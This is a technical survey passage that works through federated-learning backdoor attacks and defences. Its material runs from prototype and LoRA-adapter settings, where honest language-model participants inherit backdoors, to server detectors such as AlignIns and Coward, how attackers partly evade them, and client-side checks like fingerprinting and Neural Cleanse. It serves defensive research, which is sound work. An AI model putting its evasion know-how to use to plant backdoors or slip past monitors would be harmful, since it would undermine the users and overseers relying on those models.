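In prototype-based learning, each client sends the server a prototype for each class it holds, rather than model parameters. A prototype is the average of the feature vectors the client's model produces for a class. The server combines the prototypes, and clients train their own models to produce features close to the combined prototypes.

*BAPFL* (Zeng, Lou and colleagues, 2025) identifies two reasons why ordinary backdoors do badly here. Malicious prototypes influence the features but not the layer that makes the final decision, and some clients have no examples of the target class, so their models never learn to predict it. The ASR rose when the researchers gave every client examples of that class.

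Zeng and colleagues' own attack distorts the shared prototypes and trains a separate trigger for each possible target class. With 20 clients, each holding about five of the ten classes, its mean attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 was 77% to 82% when 10% to 40% of clients were malicious. Two older attacks stayed between 10% and 14%. The comparison somewhat favours the new attack, because Zeng and colleagues assume that the attacker may know which classes the honest clients hold.

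### What the averages leave out

Zeng and colleagues repeated every experiment ten times and report the average over all honest clients. Repetition makes that average more reliable but doesn't show how much clients differ, and their explanation predicts that the differences should be large. In their tests the target for a digit $y$ is $9-y$. A client with five of the ten digits has a 4/9 chance, or 44%, of also having the target for a given one of them. The older attack with a split trigger had a mean ASR of 42.44% on MNIST when a fifth of the clients were malicious. It may have worked nearly every time the client had the target class and never otherwise, or moderately well throughout. A breakdown by client and by target class would distinguish the two.

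Birhan and colleagues report a spread for DCInject's results but don't specify whether it is across clients or repeated runs. It is probably across clients, because the spread in main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 6.31 points, which would be large for repeated runs but unremarkable for clients with different data.

Bad-PFL's main results are also averages, but Fan and colleagues plot the individual clients' ASRs in an appendix. With FedRep only two clients were below 90%. With FedBN the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles were 84%, 90% and 96%, while the mean was 82.22%. The mean is lower than the ASR of three-quarters of the clients, so a few clients must have been much less affected. If there are 100 clients and the upper three quarters are at least at those percentiles, the average ASR of the lowest quarter can be no more than

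$$\frac{8222 - 25\,(84 + 90 + 96)}{25} \approx 59\%$$

Fan and colleagues suggest that private normalisation layers led these clients to learn different features from those the malicious clients learned. A good way to test this would be to find out what the least-affected clients had in common.

The definition of the ASR also covers "clients' personalized models" without excluding the malicious clients. If the average included the ten malicious models and each had an ASR of 100%, Neurotoxin's 28.41% with FedRep would correspond to an average of only about 20% for honest clients.

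### Four airlines, five runs

The study of aircraft engines by Mitra and colleagues comes closest to the reporting that personalised models need, because it separates the attacker's results from those of the honest clients and gives the result of every run. The experiment had four operators, one of them malicious. Two operators had engines that fail in one way, and the other two had engines that fail in two ways. The models were trained with FedRep, with one private head for estimating an engine's remaining life and another for flagging imminent faults. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of failing engines that a model classifies as healthy when the trigger is present.

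| Run | Round of the model tested | Attacker's ASR | Mean ASR, three honest clients | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 80.0% | 81.4% | −1.4 |
| 2 | 11 | 18.2% | 14.1% | +4.1 |
| 3 | 45 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 |
| 4 | 35 | 61.7% | 61.2% | +0.5 |
| 5 | 21 | 48.1% | 59.9% | −11.8 |
| Mean | 31.8 | 61.6% | 63.3% | −1.7 |

On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference between attacker and honest clients was −0.017 ± 0.060. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired results by ranking their differences, gave p = 0.875. This does not show that the two groups were equal, because the test could not have reached the usual 5% level with so few pairs. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0625 with five pairs, and it was 0.125 here because one pair was tied. Mitra and colleagues also warn against reading such results as evidence of equality.

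The 95% interval for the difference, from −9.1 to +5.7 points, is more useful. Given that interval, the private heads are unlikely to have kept honest clients' ASR far below the attacker's on average. But five runs are too few to tell whether personalisation reduced the ASR for everyone. The honest clients' mean was 63.3%, compared with 94.9% under plain averaging without private heads, and its 95% interval runs from 23.5% to 103.1%, even though an ASR can't exceed 100%. An airline would also deploy the model from a single run, and single runs vary more than their mean. Mitra and colleagues conclude that one can learn almost nothing from the interval about whether a given deployment would be safe.

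They attribute the apparent improvement to the choice of round. In each run they tested the model from the round with the best score on engine-life predictions, and in runs 2 and 5 that round came early, before the backdoor had fully developed. The correlation between the chosen round and the honest clients' ASR is 0.91, which fits this explanation but was calculated from only five points. Testing every run at the same round as well would have been a better check.

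The honest clients' results are still averages over three clients. In run 3 all three must have had an ASR of 100%, and in run 2 none can have exceeded 42.3%, but in run 4 one client could have had an ASR of 0% while the other two averaged 92%. Each model was also tested on engines from both fleets, not only the kind its operator flies. Using the same inputs for every model ensures that differences come from the models, but it doesn't show how exposed each operator is. Measuring that also requires testing each model on its own operator's engines.

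These results seem to conflict with those of Fan and colleagues, who found that private heads under FedRep blocked most attacks, possibly because the aircraft trigger alters a temperature sensor on which honest models already rely. Honest heads may therefore respond to the trigger without having been trained on poisoned examples. The two studies' findings on the shared layers are consistent. When Mitra and colleagues applied Krum to those layers, the honest clients' mean ASR fell to 2.8% and the attacker's own ASR fell to 2.7%, even though the attacker was still training its heads on poisoned data. However, the typical error rose from 15.8 to 17.6 flight cycles, and the trigger was not designed to evade Krum.

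### Language models with their own adapters

Clients that fine-tune a large language model together usually train only an adapter. In the common LoRA design, the adapter changes a layer by adding the product of two small matrices, $BA$. How much of the adapter is specific to each client depends on the method. In *ProtegoFed* (2026), the server sends every client the same adapter, so one test covers all of them until they train it further. *RBLA+* (2026) describes alternatives, including FFA-LoRA, in which clients train and share $B$ but keep a common $A$ fixed, and FedSA-LoRA, in which clients train both matrices but the server combines only one.

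Under FedSA-LoRA, the effect of a backdoor in the shared matrix would depend on each client's private matrix, much as it depends on the private head in FedRep. For example, if the shared matrix turns a trigger word into a signal of 3, a client whose private matrix doubles that signal gets an effect of 6, while a client whose private matrix cancels it gets none. Testing the shared matrix alone could not reveal this difference. Searches found no 2026 study that measures a triggered backdoor client by client in such a system.

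The nearest evidence comes from Biswas and colleagues' study of a serverless network in which each participant keeps its own adapter. Without a defence, the attacker's neighbours reached a mean ASR of 48% to 63% across four combinations of language model and data set, although they had never trained on a triggered example. They also passed part of the backdoor on to their own neighbours. Each participant's adapter changes twice in a round, first through training on local data and then through averaging with its neighbours' adapters. Measuring the ASR after each change would show whether local training weakens the backdoor before the next exchange restores it.

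## How well can the server detect the clients that plant a backdoor?

An honest server receives an update from every client it picks, so it can look for updates that carry a backdoor and leave them out of the average. This detection applies only to backdoors that malicious clients plant, and it requires the server to see each update separately.

### What an update can reveal

The simplest signal is an update's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A malicious client that enlarges its update to survive averaging will stand out, but a more careful attacker can keep its updates to an ordinary length. *Coward* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 clients, including one attacker, and the attacker's updates were slightly shorter than most honest ones.

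A server can also compare directions with cosine similarity, the measure that Lai and colleagues applied to clients' labels. For the updates (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is

$$\frac{3\times 4+4\times 3}{5\times 5}=0.96$$

The cosine similarity of two updates is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Length makes no difference, so (3, 4) and (30, 40) have a similarity of 1.

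Some detectors flag updates that point away from the rest, but FoolsGold flags updates that are too similar to one another, on the assumption that attackers work together. When Li and colleagues made 30% to 70% of the clients malicious and gave them all the same goal, FoolsGold caught every one. When the attackers chose different targets, it caught 23% to 38% of them.

The cosine similarity between two updates reduces millions of entries to one number. For more detail, a server can check whether an update changes parameters in the same direction as most clients' updates. If it keeps records, it can also compare an update with a prediction based on the client's earlier updates. Or it can train the model on an extra task before sending it out, then test how well each returned model still performs that task.

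### AlignIns: angles and signs

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) presents AlignIns, a detector that combines angles and signs. The server first calculates the cosine similarity between each update and the current global model. Malicious clients train for two tasks at once, so their cosine similarities tend to be close to one another and differ from those of honest clients.

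The server then finds the majority sign for each parameter. It compares these signs with the largest 30% of each update's entries, because the many small entries in a large network would mostly add noise. For an update $\Delta_i$, the sign agreement is

$$\rho_i=\frac{\text{number of the } k \text{ largest entries of } \Delta_i \text{ with the majority sign}}{k}$$

Each update now has two values, a cosine and a sign agreement. For each kind of value, the server measures how far an update is from the median, in standard deviations:

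$$z_i=\frac{x_i-\mathrm{median}(x)}{\sigma}$$

The server discards any update for which either $z_i$ is above 1 or below −1. Suppose five clients have sign agreements of 0.70, 0.72, 0.74, 0.76 and 0.40. The median is 0.72 and the standard deviation is 0.13, so the last client's $z$ is −2.4 and the server discards its update. The other four clients' $z$ values are within 0.3 of zero. An attacker can't avoid detection by copying the majority sign everywhere, because an agreement of 1 is unusually high.

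Finally, the server shortens any remaining update that is longer than the median and averages the results.

In the main tests, 4 of 20 clients were malicious. With non-IID data, the mean attack success rate over three attacks was 1.8% on CIFAR-10 and 0.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 53.6% and 98.7% under plain averaging. An idealised server given the identities of the malicious clients did about equally well.

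Detection may explain only part of the fall in ASR. In one of the non-IID tests on CIFAR-10, the ASR was 86.3% with plain averaging, 94.1% with the sign check alone, 77.6% with the cosine check alone and 47.0% with both checks. It fell to 1.7% only when the server also shortened the remaining updates. Xu and colleagues suggest that shortening updates also helps the server recognise malicious ones, but they report ASR and accuracy, not how many malicious updates the server caught, so it is hard to separate the effect of better detection from the direct effect of shortening.

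The limit of one standard deviation is also strict. If the values followed a bell curve and nobody was attacking, each check would reject about 32% of honest updates. If the checks were also independent, about 53% would fail at least one. Accuracy without an attack nevertheless fell only slightly on CIFAR-100 with non-IID data (59.2%, compared with 63.3% for plain averaging) and even less on CIFAR-10. Discarding many honest updates may have little effect on the average if the remaining clients have similar data, but it could badly hurt a client whose data nobody else has.

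### Coward: a planted task

Li and colleagues' detector relies on how backdoors interact. Training a second backdoor with a different target class into a model makes the first fade much faster than ordinary training would. Two backdoors with the same target class tend to coexist.

The server therefore plants a harmless backdoor of its own, called a watermark. For a model that classifies CIFAR-10 photos, it takes 1,000 images of handwritten characters, unrelated to the clients' task, and labels each kind of character with one of the photo classes. It adds a trigger to a fifth of these images and briefly trains the model to put them in one chosen class. A penalty keeps the model close to its previous state.

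The clients then train as usual. Honest clients mostly preserve the watermark, while a malicious client's own backdoor overwrites it. When the clients return their models, the server measures how often each model still assigns the triggered characters to the chosen class, and excludes any client whose rate is below 5%.

An earlier detector, BackdoorIndicator, worked in the opposite way to Coward. It planted a task that a malicious client's backdoor would help preserve, then flagged the clients whose models retained it best. But neural networks often confidently assign unfamiliar images to some class without good reason, so many honest clients' models seemed to retain the task too. This tendency is less likely to make Coward mistake an honest client for a malicious one.

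For CIFAR-100 with one attacker, the table gives the share of malicious updates caught and the share of honest updates wrongly flagged. Clients' data differ more at α = 0.3 than at α = 0.9.

| Detector | α = 0.9: caught / wrongly flagged | α = 0.3: caught / wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum: keeps the updates closest to the others | 98% / 22.4% | 2% / 33.1% |
| FLAME: groups updates by direction | 97% / 22.6% | 5% / 32.8% |
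| DeepSight: also compares the models' predictions | 39% / 32.6% | 75% / 65.3% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 95% / 47.0% | 76% / 43.6% |
| Coward | 98% / 2.9% | 98% / 8.6% |

Li and colleagues also tested an attacker that guesses the watermark's class and plants a similar watermark to avoid detection. When the attacker changed its guess every round, Coward detected 62.5% of its updates instead of 100%. The global model's ASR reached only 22.9%, because the attacker's watermark interfered with its own backdoor. By the same reasoning, a backdoor with the same target class as the watermark might leave the watermark intact. If both classes were chosen at random from ten, they would match one time in ten.

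### Counting updates and counting clients

Three rates describe a detector's mistakes:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{false positive rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

$TP$ is the number of malicious items the detector flags and $FN$ the number it misses. $FP$ is the number of honest items it flags and $TN$ the number it lets through. The items can be updates or clients, and the choice changes the results.

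Dao and colleagues measure detection by counting updates. They calculate precision and recall only in rounds with at least one malicious client, and the false positive rate only in rounds with none. To count clients, the server needs a rule for combining its decisions about a client's updates into one decision about the client. It also needs to know which updates came from the same client, which is impossible if clients upload anonymously, as Xu and colleagues assume.

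Suppose an honest client takes part in 20 rounds and the false positive rate for updates is 5%. If one flag is enough for permanent exclusion, the client has a 64% chance of exclusion, assuming the errors are independent:

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$$

If the server excludes a client only after five flags, the chance falls to about 0.3%. But a malicious client that attacks in only three of its 20 rounds would then usually avoid exclusion. Even if the detector caught 90% of its malicious updates, the client would reach five flags only about one time in six.

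In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the server ignores a flagged client's model only for that round and judges the client afresh in the next. An honest client flagged by mistake therefore loses less than it would under permanent exclusion, but an attacker gets another chance every round.

### Rare attackers and false alarms

Suppose 10 of 1,000 clients are malicious, and a detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. It will flag 9 of the malicious clients and about 50 of the 990 honest ones:

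$$\text{precision}=\frac{0.90\times 10}{0.90\times 10+0.05\times 990}=\frac{9}{58.5}\approx 15\%$$

More than five out of six flagged clients are honest. If 300 clients were malicious, the same detector would flag 270 of them and 35 honest clients, for a precision of 89%. With a single malicious client, precision would be below 2%.

Experiments with many attackers are therefore a poor guide to how far to trust an alarm in practice. Dou and colleagues made 30% of clients malicious by default, and Xu and colleagues 20%. Chen and colleagues argue that a small percentage is more realistic, because breaking into many devices is expensive. A client-targeted backdoor may need very few malicious clients, which would make these experiments an even poorer guide.

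Even with Coward's detection rates, many of the flagged updates would be honest. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.3, Coward caught 99% of malicious updates and wrongly flagged 9.6% of honest ones. With one attacker among the ten clients in a round, about 53% of flagged updates would be malicious. With 10 attackers among 1,000 clients, only about 9% would be. Such a detector could still be useful for deciding which updates to skip, but it would be a poor basis for accusing a bank of fraud.

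### Good detection, failed protection

Dao and colleagues tested six detectors on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 10 of them malicious. Ten clients took part in each round. These are the results for a fixed patch and for IBA, the strongest attack. ASR is the mean over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

| Detector | Fixed patch: precision / recall | Fixed patch: ASR | IBA: precision / recall | IBA: ASR |
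|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 4.1% / 11.5% | 84.2% | 4.1% / 11.1% | 100% |
| DeepSight | 6.7% / 10.4% | 68.2% | 1.2% / 1.2% | 100% |
| RFLBAT: looks for outliers in a simplified map of the updates | 26.3% / 36.2% | 39.0% | 21.8% / 35.2% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.0% / 83.0% | 12.2% | 81.8% / 81.8% | 100% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 10.7% / 66.6% | 81.6% | 13.5% / 99.3% | 100% |
| FLDetector | 40.0% / 20.0% | 51.9% | 40.0% / 20.0% | 100% |

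Dao and colleagues gave Multi-Krum the number of malicious updates in each round, an advantage no real server would have. Multi-Krum discarded exactly that many updates, so its precision and recall are identical.

Multi-Krum caught about 82% of IBA's malicious updates, but the attack success rate (ASR) was still 100%. Over 300 rounds, the server would have received about 300 malicious updates, so about 55 would have got through. Multi-Krum's recall against the fixed patch differed by only about one percentage point, but the ASR was 12.2%. IBA's trigger depends less on poisoning, since optimised triggers can also work on clean models.

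BackdoorIndicator's recall of 99.3% against IBA does not show that it detects malicious clients well, because it was probably flagging nearly every client. Flagging every update in this experiment would give a recall of 100% and a precision of about 15%. On FEMNIST, BackdoorIndicator's false positive rate was 99.1% in rounds without any malicious client, and main-task accuracy fell to 61.3%, from 74.8% under plain averaging.

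FLAME raised the fixed patch's ASR from 58.2% under plain averaging to 84.2%. It discarded many more honest updates than malicious ones, which gave the attackers a larger share of the average.

Dao and colleagues write that precision and recall drop to near-random levels against IBA and A3FL, another attack with optimised triggers. This does not match their table for Multi-Krum, whose precision and recall stayed above 80% against both attacks. It is more accurate to conclude that high detection rates did not protect the model.

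The ranking of detectors also changes from one data set to another. DeepSight caught 93.7% of the fixed patch's malicious updates on FEMNIST but 10.4% on CIFAR-10. Multi-Krum's recall against IBA was 0.2% on FEMNIST and 81.8% on CIFAR-10.

The ASR can also differ widely between detectors with similar recall. At α = 0.3 on CIFAR-10, FLAME caught 62% of malicious updates in Li and colleagues' tests, and the ASR was 88.5%. Coward caught 62.5% of the guessing attacker's updates, and the ASR was 22.9%. The attacks differed, so these results don't show which detector is better, but they do show why an evaluator has to measure the ASR as well as recall. For a client-targeted backdoor, the evaluator needs the per-client ASR, which is not reported for any of these experiments.

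### FLDetector and a client's history

FLDetector, from 2022, predicts each client's next update from its previous one:

$$\hat\Delta_t^k=\Delta_{t-1}^k+\hat H_t\,(w_t-w_{t-1})$$

Here $\Delta_{t-1}^k$ is client $k$'s last update, $w_t-w_{t-1}$ is the change in the global model since then, and $\hat H_t$ is an estimate of how updates respond to such a change. The server averages the distance between each client's predicted and actual updates over several rounds to get a suspicion score. It sorts the clients into groups by score, treats the group with the higher scores as malicious and restarts training without it.

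Khan and colleagues also tested the method after adding small amounts of noise to the images or labels. It made no mistakes on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On FEMNIST, it missed every malicious client and flagged no honest ones. They attribute this to the writers' updates already being far apart, which can make a malicious update hard to distinguish. As in their other experiments, the attack was not a backdoor.

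Other results on FEMNIST range from poor to good. In Dao and colleagues' tests, FLDetector caught about 21% of malicious updates, with a precision of about 10.5%. Roughly a tenth of the updates were malicious, so flagging updates at random would have been about as precise. Dou and colleagues, by contrast, report that FLDetector missed only 8% to 11% of malicious clients under three attacks, two of them backdoors. They may have swapped the labels on their columns for missed attackers and false alarms, because the overall accuracy they report matches those columns only if the labels are switched. In that case, FLDetector missed 3% to 15% of malicious clients.

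Differences in client participation probably explain part of the disagreement. All 300 clients took part in every round of Dou and colleagues' experiments, so the server had a full history of each client. Dao and colleagues' server picked 30 of 3,550 clients per round, so it rarely saw the same client twice in a row. For this reason, Khan and colleagues consider FLDetector unsuitable for large networks of phones.

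How often clients take part can't explain Khan and colleagues' result, because their clients also took part in every round. The grouping step might explain it. If the server decides that all the scores belong to one group, it flags nobody. If it always forms two groups, it flags some honest clients even when there is no attacker. Dou and colleagues found that FLDetector classified 63% of clients correctly on FEMNIST without an attack, so it flagged 37% of honest clients.

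### Why honest clients look suspicious

A detector that searches for unusual updates relies on honest updates resembling one another, which they may not do when the data is non-IID. Suppose most banks' updates point in the direction (1, 0). A malicious bank sends (4, 3), which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with that direction. An honest bank that lends only to farmers sends (3, 4), which has a similarity of 0.6. A server that removes the least similar update will remove the honest bank's update and keep the malicious one.

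Li and colleagues found this pattern on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.3. Some honest clients had a lot of data from only a few classes, while the attacker's data were unremarkable. Detectors most often misjudged the clients with the largest and most variable updates. These errors are not independent from round to round, because a client like the farmers' bank would look unusual every time. Requiring several flags before excluding a client therefore does not help much.

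An overall false positive rate can hide a much higher rate among honest clients with unusual data. Suppose 50 of the 990 honest clients in the earlier example have unusual data and account for 40 of the 50 false alarms. The overall rate is about 5%, but it is 80% for those 50 clients and about 1% for the other 940.

Rodríguez-Barroso, Luzón and Herrera (2024), in *RAB²-DEF*, count these exclusions directly. They use the term "poor clients" for honest clients with skewed data, and measure fairness by how many of them the server discards in each round. Their own detector works out which pixels each client's model relies on to classify a set of test images, and discards clients whose patterns differ too much from the rest. They compared it with DDaBA, an earlier method that judges clients by accuracy. These are the average numbers discarded per round under a backdoor attack, apparently out of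 five malicious and five poor clients:

| Data | Malicious: DDaBA | Malicious: RAB²-DEF | Poor: DDaBA | Poor: RAB²-DEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed-EMNIST (digits) | 3.83 | 4.65 | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.52 | 4.35 | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.39 | 4.18 | 1.72 | 0.31 |

RAB²-DEF caught more attackers and discarded fewer poor clients than DDaBA on all three data sets. With five poor clients on CIFAR-10, their false positive rate was about 34% under DDaBA and 6% under RAB²-DEF. This rate leaves out honest clients with ordinary data, so we can't tell whether poor clients were wrongly discarded more often than other honest clients. RAB²-DEF needs test images on the server, which many real servers would not have.

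On CIFAR-10, the poor clients' mean accuracy was 70.1% with DDaBA and 85.2% with RAB²-DEF. This comparison assumes that a discarded client has to use the model it trained alone. If the server ignored the client's update but still sent it the global model, the client would probably lose less accuracy, although that model would have learned nothing from the client's data.

The server may be especially likely to exclude victims by mistake. In Lai and colleagues' study, the clients most affected by the backdoor had data similar to the attacker's, so a detector that identifies malicious updates by their direction could flag those clients too.

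### What detection leaves out

Even with a perfect list of malicious clients, finding the victims would still require per-client tests. If the server removes an attacker in round 200, the backdoor may already be in the global model, and some clients may keep using a copy of that model.

Secure aggregation hides the signals that all these detectors need, unless the protocol adds a private way to inspect updates. Dao and colleagues explicitly assume a trustworthy server that sees every update unencrypted.

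Few platforms seem to use such defences. Chen and colleagues surveyed 14 platforms for running or simulating federated learning, and only three listed a defence against poisoning: IBM FL, Alibaba's FedScope and Flower. All three offer Krum, and FedScope and Flower also offer Bulyan, a related filter. Five of the nine industrial platforms lack secure aggregation, so their servers could inspect individual updates, but of those five only FedScope lists a defence. Chen and colleagues attribute the low uptake to complexity, the computation required and the need for extra infrastructure.

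None of these methods helps if the server is the attacker, as in *Sniper Backdoor*. A malicious server could even use Coward as an excuse, because Coward requires the server to plant a hidden trigger in the model it sends out. A client that found the trigger could not easily tell whether it was a watermark or an attack.

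## How can a client find and describe a backdoor in its own model?

If the server is the attacker, the victim has to examine its own model. In the attack by Abad and colleagues, the server sends one client an altered model and everyone else a clean one. The victim does not know the trigger, but its copy differs from all the others, and clients can check for that with little effort.

### Comparing fingerprints

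A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, often 32 bytes long. Changing one parameter of a model gives a completely different fingerprint, so clients can compare large models by exchanging only their fingerprints. If Banks A and C have the same fingerprint and Bank B has a different one, the server has sent B a different model.

A match proves only that the copies are identical. If malicious clients have planted a backdoor in the global model, everyone receives it and all the fingerprints match. A mismatch does not show which copy is bad, and both may be fine if one client has a model from an earlier round. The banks would have to examine both copies to find out.

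The clients also need a channel that the server does not control. They normally communicate only through the server, and *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* points out that a malicious server could replace each fingerprint with the one the recipient expects. Digital signatures prevent this if clients already have one another's public keys from a trusted source. A server that controls some of the clients can still make them sign a false fingerprint, so a client should compare fingerprints with several others. If a fifth of the other clients were colluding with the server, the chance of picking five colluders in five random choices would be about 0.03%.

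Exchanging signed fingerprints can add a round of communication. *Flamingo* (2023), a secure aggregation protocol, describes a way to avoid this. Clients include the fingerprint of the model they received when they generate the random masks that hide their updates. The masks cancel only if the clients received the same model; otherwise, the server gets noise instead of the sum of the updates. In the *NOMAI* (2026) protocol, committees check that they all received the same model weights before computation begins, and stop if they did not.

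Both protocols are meant to prevent a server from isolating one client's update. A server that plants a backdoor in the last model it sends out needs no further updates, so a check built into aggregation happens too early to catch it. The advertising attack by Zhu, Dai and colleagues, for example, took place after the last round of training. Clients should therefore compare fingerprints of the model copies they deploy.

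A client can also check its copy without comparing it with anyone else's. *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (2025) describes a protocol in which each client verifies that the server combined the updates correctly. This check should expose an altered copy, but it would not catch a malicious client's update that the server combined correctly.

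Comparing fingerprints of whole models doesn't help when the models are supposed to differ. If clients share only some layers, they can still compare those. Under FedRep, the shared layers include every parameter the server sends, because each client trains its own head. But if the server builds a different head or adapter for each client, the client has nothing to compare it with. Asynchronous training causes the same problem because clients work from different versions of the model.

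### Searching for the trigger

If a client can't compare its model with other clients' models, or if every client has the same suspicious model, it can search its own model for a trigger. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) is based on the idea that a backdoor creates a shortcut, so a small patch can send almost any image to the target class, while sending images to another class requires a larger change.

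For each class $t$, the method looks for the smallest patch that sends images there. The patch consists of a mask $m$, which sets how strongly to change each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and a pattern $\Delta$, which gives the new colours:

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta, \qquad \min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(t, f(x')\big) + \lambda \sum_j m_j$$

The error $\ell$ is small when the model $f$ assigns the changed image $x'$ to class $t$, and the sum of the mask's entries is the size of the patch. The method adjusts $\lambda$ so that the patch stays small but works on more than 99% of the images.

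The search gives one size $s_t$ per class. To find a suspiciously small one, the method calculates an anomaly index:

$$A_t = \frac{|s_t - \mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}}$$

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the sizes from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equivalent to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. The method flags a class if its index is above 2 and its patch is smaller than the median.

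Suppose a model has ten classes with patch sizes of 20, 90, 95, 98, 100, 102, 105, 108, 110 and 112. The median is 101. The distances from it, in order of size, are 1, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 11, 11 and 81, so the MAD is 6.5. The smallest patch has an index of

$$\frac{|20-101|}{1.4826 \times 6.5} = \frac{81}{9.64} \approx 8.4$$

No other class scores above 1.2, so the method flags only the first.

Wang and colleagues tested backdoored and clean versions of six image classifiers. The highest index was above 3 in every backdoored model and below 2 in every clean one. The method also flagged the correct target class each time. However, in a model that recognises 1,283 people's faces, it flagged 23 other people as well, so a client would still have had to work out which of the 24 was the real target.

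### Why the search missed *Sniper Backdoor*

Abad and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on the fixed-patch version of their attack. The target class never scored above 2. The method mostly produced false alarms, giving high scores to several other classes.

They attribute the failure to the attack's single source class. If a patch turns only 0s into 9s, the other digits have no shortcut to 9. A search that uses images of every digit has to find a patch that also works on the other digits, so the patch for class 9 ends up about as large as the rest. In the example above, the patch size would rise from 20 to something like 100, and the anomaly would disappear.

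Wang and colleagues anticipated triggers that work only on inputs from certain classes, and proposed an extension for them. One remedy is to search for a trigger separately for each pair of source and target classes. This takes 90 searches instead of ten when there are ten classes, and about 1.6 million when there are 1,283.

A client can shorten the list by starting only from classes it handles. If it has only 0s and 1s, it needs 18 searches, and a backdoor that works only on 5s would not affect its inputs. Some pairs of classes are naturally close, so a small patch may turn a 1 into a 7 even on a clean model. The client should therefore run the same search on an older model it trusts before concluding that there is a backdoor.

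Abad and colleagues did not run Neural Cleanse on their other kind of trigger, which varies from image to image, because the method looks for one patch that works on many images. Zhu, Ning and colleagues had already reported in 2021 that methods that depend on finding a planted trigger fail against backdoors aimed at one or a few specific samples, because these backdoors have no such trigger. The handwriting attack by Sun and colleagues poses a similar problem, since it uses no patch.

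Abad and colleagues also tried smoothing, which combines the predictions of many slightly altered copies of a model to try to remove the backdoor's effect. They added random noise to the parameters of 1,000 copies, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell by less than 1%. The full defence also adds noise during training and limits the size of the parameters. They left out the size limit because it would need an honest server, so their result applies only to smoothing.

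### Testing a model on clients' own data

Clients can also look for a backdoor's side effects on ordinary inputs, without finding the trigger. In *BaFFLe*, by Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), the server sends each new global model to ten random clients, along with about 20 previously accepted models. For every class, each client calculates the share of its examples that belong to the class but are assigned to another, and the share that the model wrongly assigns to the class. The client then checks whether the latest change in these error rates is unusual compared with earlier changes, and votes to accept or reject the model.

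The server rejects the model if enough clients object. In tests on CIFAR-10 photos, a threshold of five to seven votes out of ten worked best. With a history of 20 earlier models, the clients detected every attack in the main tests on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, with a false positive rate below 5%. The tests involved only three malicious updates in each of five runs, so a true miss rate of 18% would still be consistent with these results. On FEMNIST, the clients missed every attack when they had only ten earlier models.

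None of the voting clients had examples of the backdoor, so they were reacting to its side effects. An attacker can try to remove these side effects by first testing the altered model on its own data, but the attacker does not know the other clients' data. Andreina and colleagues found that BaFFLe still detected 95% to 100% of such attacks.

In *CrowdGuard*, Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022) got a much worse result for BaFFLe. The ASR remained at 80% against an attack that keeps the malicious model close to an honest one. They began from round 100, when the model was still changing quickly, whereas Andreina and colleagues waited until round 530 even in their test of early training. This may explain part of the difference, since BaFFLe relies on recent changes being small.

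CrowdGuard tests each client's uploaded model before the server combines them. The other clients run their own data through the model and record the output of every layer. They measure how far these outputs have moved from the global model's, using their own model as a reference. If the differences between models are too uneven to be due to chance, they split the models into two groups, flag the smaller group and repeat the test on the rest. Each client then votes on which models are malicious, and the server groups the votes to reduce the influence of dishonest voters.

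In nearly every experiment, CrowdGuard caught all the malicious models and flagged no honest ones, even when 49 of 100 clients were malicious. The exception was the first round of training from a random model, when it accepted every model, but the backdoor did not work at that stage. Testing other clients' models could expose those clients' private data, so CrowdGuard runs the tests inside trusted execution environments on the clients' machines. It also requires most clients to be honest.

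### Can a vote reveal a single victim?

BaFFLe and CrowdGuard both have clients vote on whether malicious clients have planted a backdoor in the shared model. If the server gives one client an altered copy, the others vote on a different model and will outvote the victim. With 1,000 clients and ten voters per round, the victim would also have only a 1% chance of voting in a given round.

If one objection were enough to reject a model, false alarms would be much more common. If each honest client wrongly objected 5% of the time, and the errors were independent, at least one of ten would object in 40% of rounds. A single malicious client could also block every model. A malicious server that counts the votes can ignore its victim's objection.

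The victim might not object, because a backdoor that barely changes accuracy on ordinary images may have few noticeable side effects. Abad and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could compare the accuracy of every client's model. Comparing fingerprints would be more sensitive, because it would reveal a difference even between equally accurate models.

A report from a minority of clients is more useful when all clients have the same model but the backdoor affects only one person's data. The client that handles those data may be the only one to see the errors. The clients could treat its objection as a reason to investigate rather than as one vote among ten. They would have to examine that client's evidence, since the other nine clients' results provide no information about the affected inputs.

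A client can also run BaFFLe's test without the server or a vote, using earlier models it has saved, but it then loses the benefit of other clients' data. Up to half of the voting clients misjudged some malicious models in tests where attackers tried to avoid detection, so one client's result is much less reliable than the group's.

### Screening a model before training

In *Hear No Evil*, Wang and Li (2025) describe a check for clients that do not trust the server. They designed it to detect servers that alter a model to extract private data and did not test it on backdoors.

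When a model arrives, the client trains it for five short steps on 128 of its own examples. It records the mean, spread and largest value of the parameters or outputs in a few layers that such attacks often alter. If any of these values changes too sharply between steps, the client refuses to take part in the round. The check took 0.72 to 0.88 seconds on an RTX 4090, a powerful graphics card.

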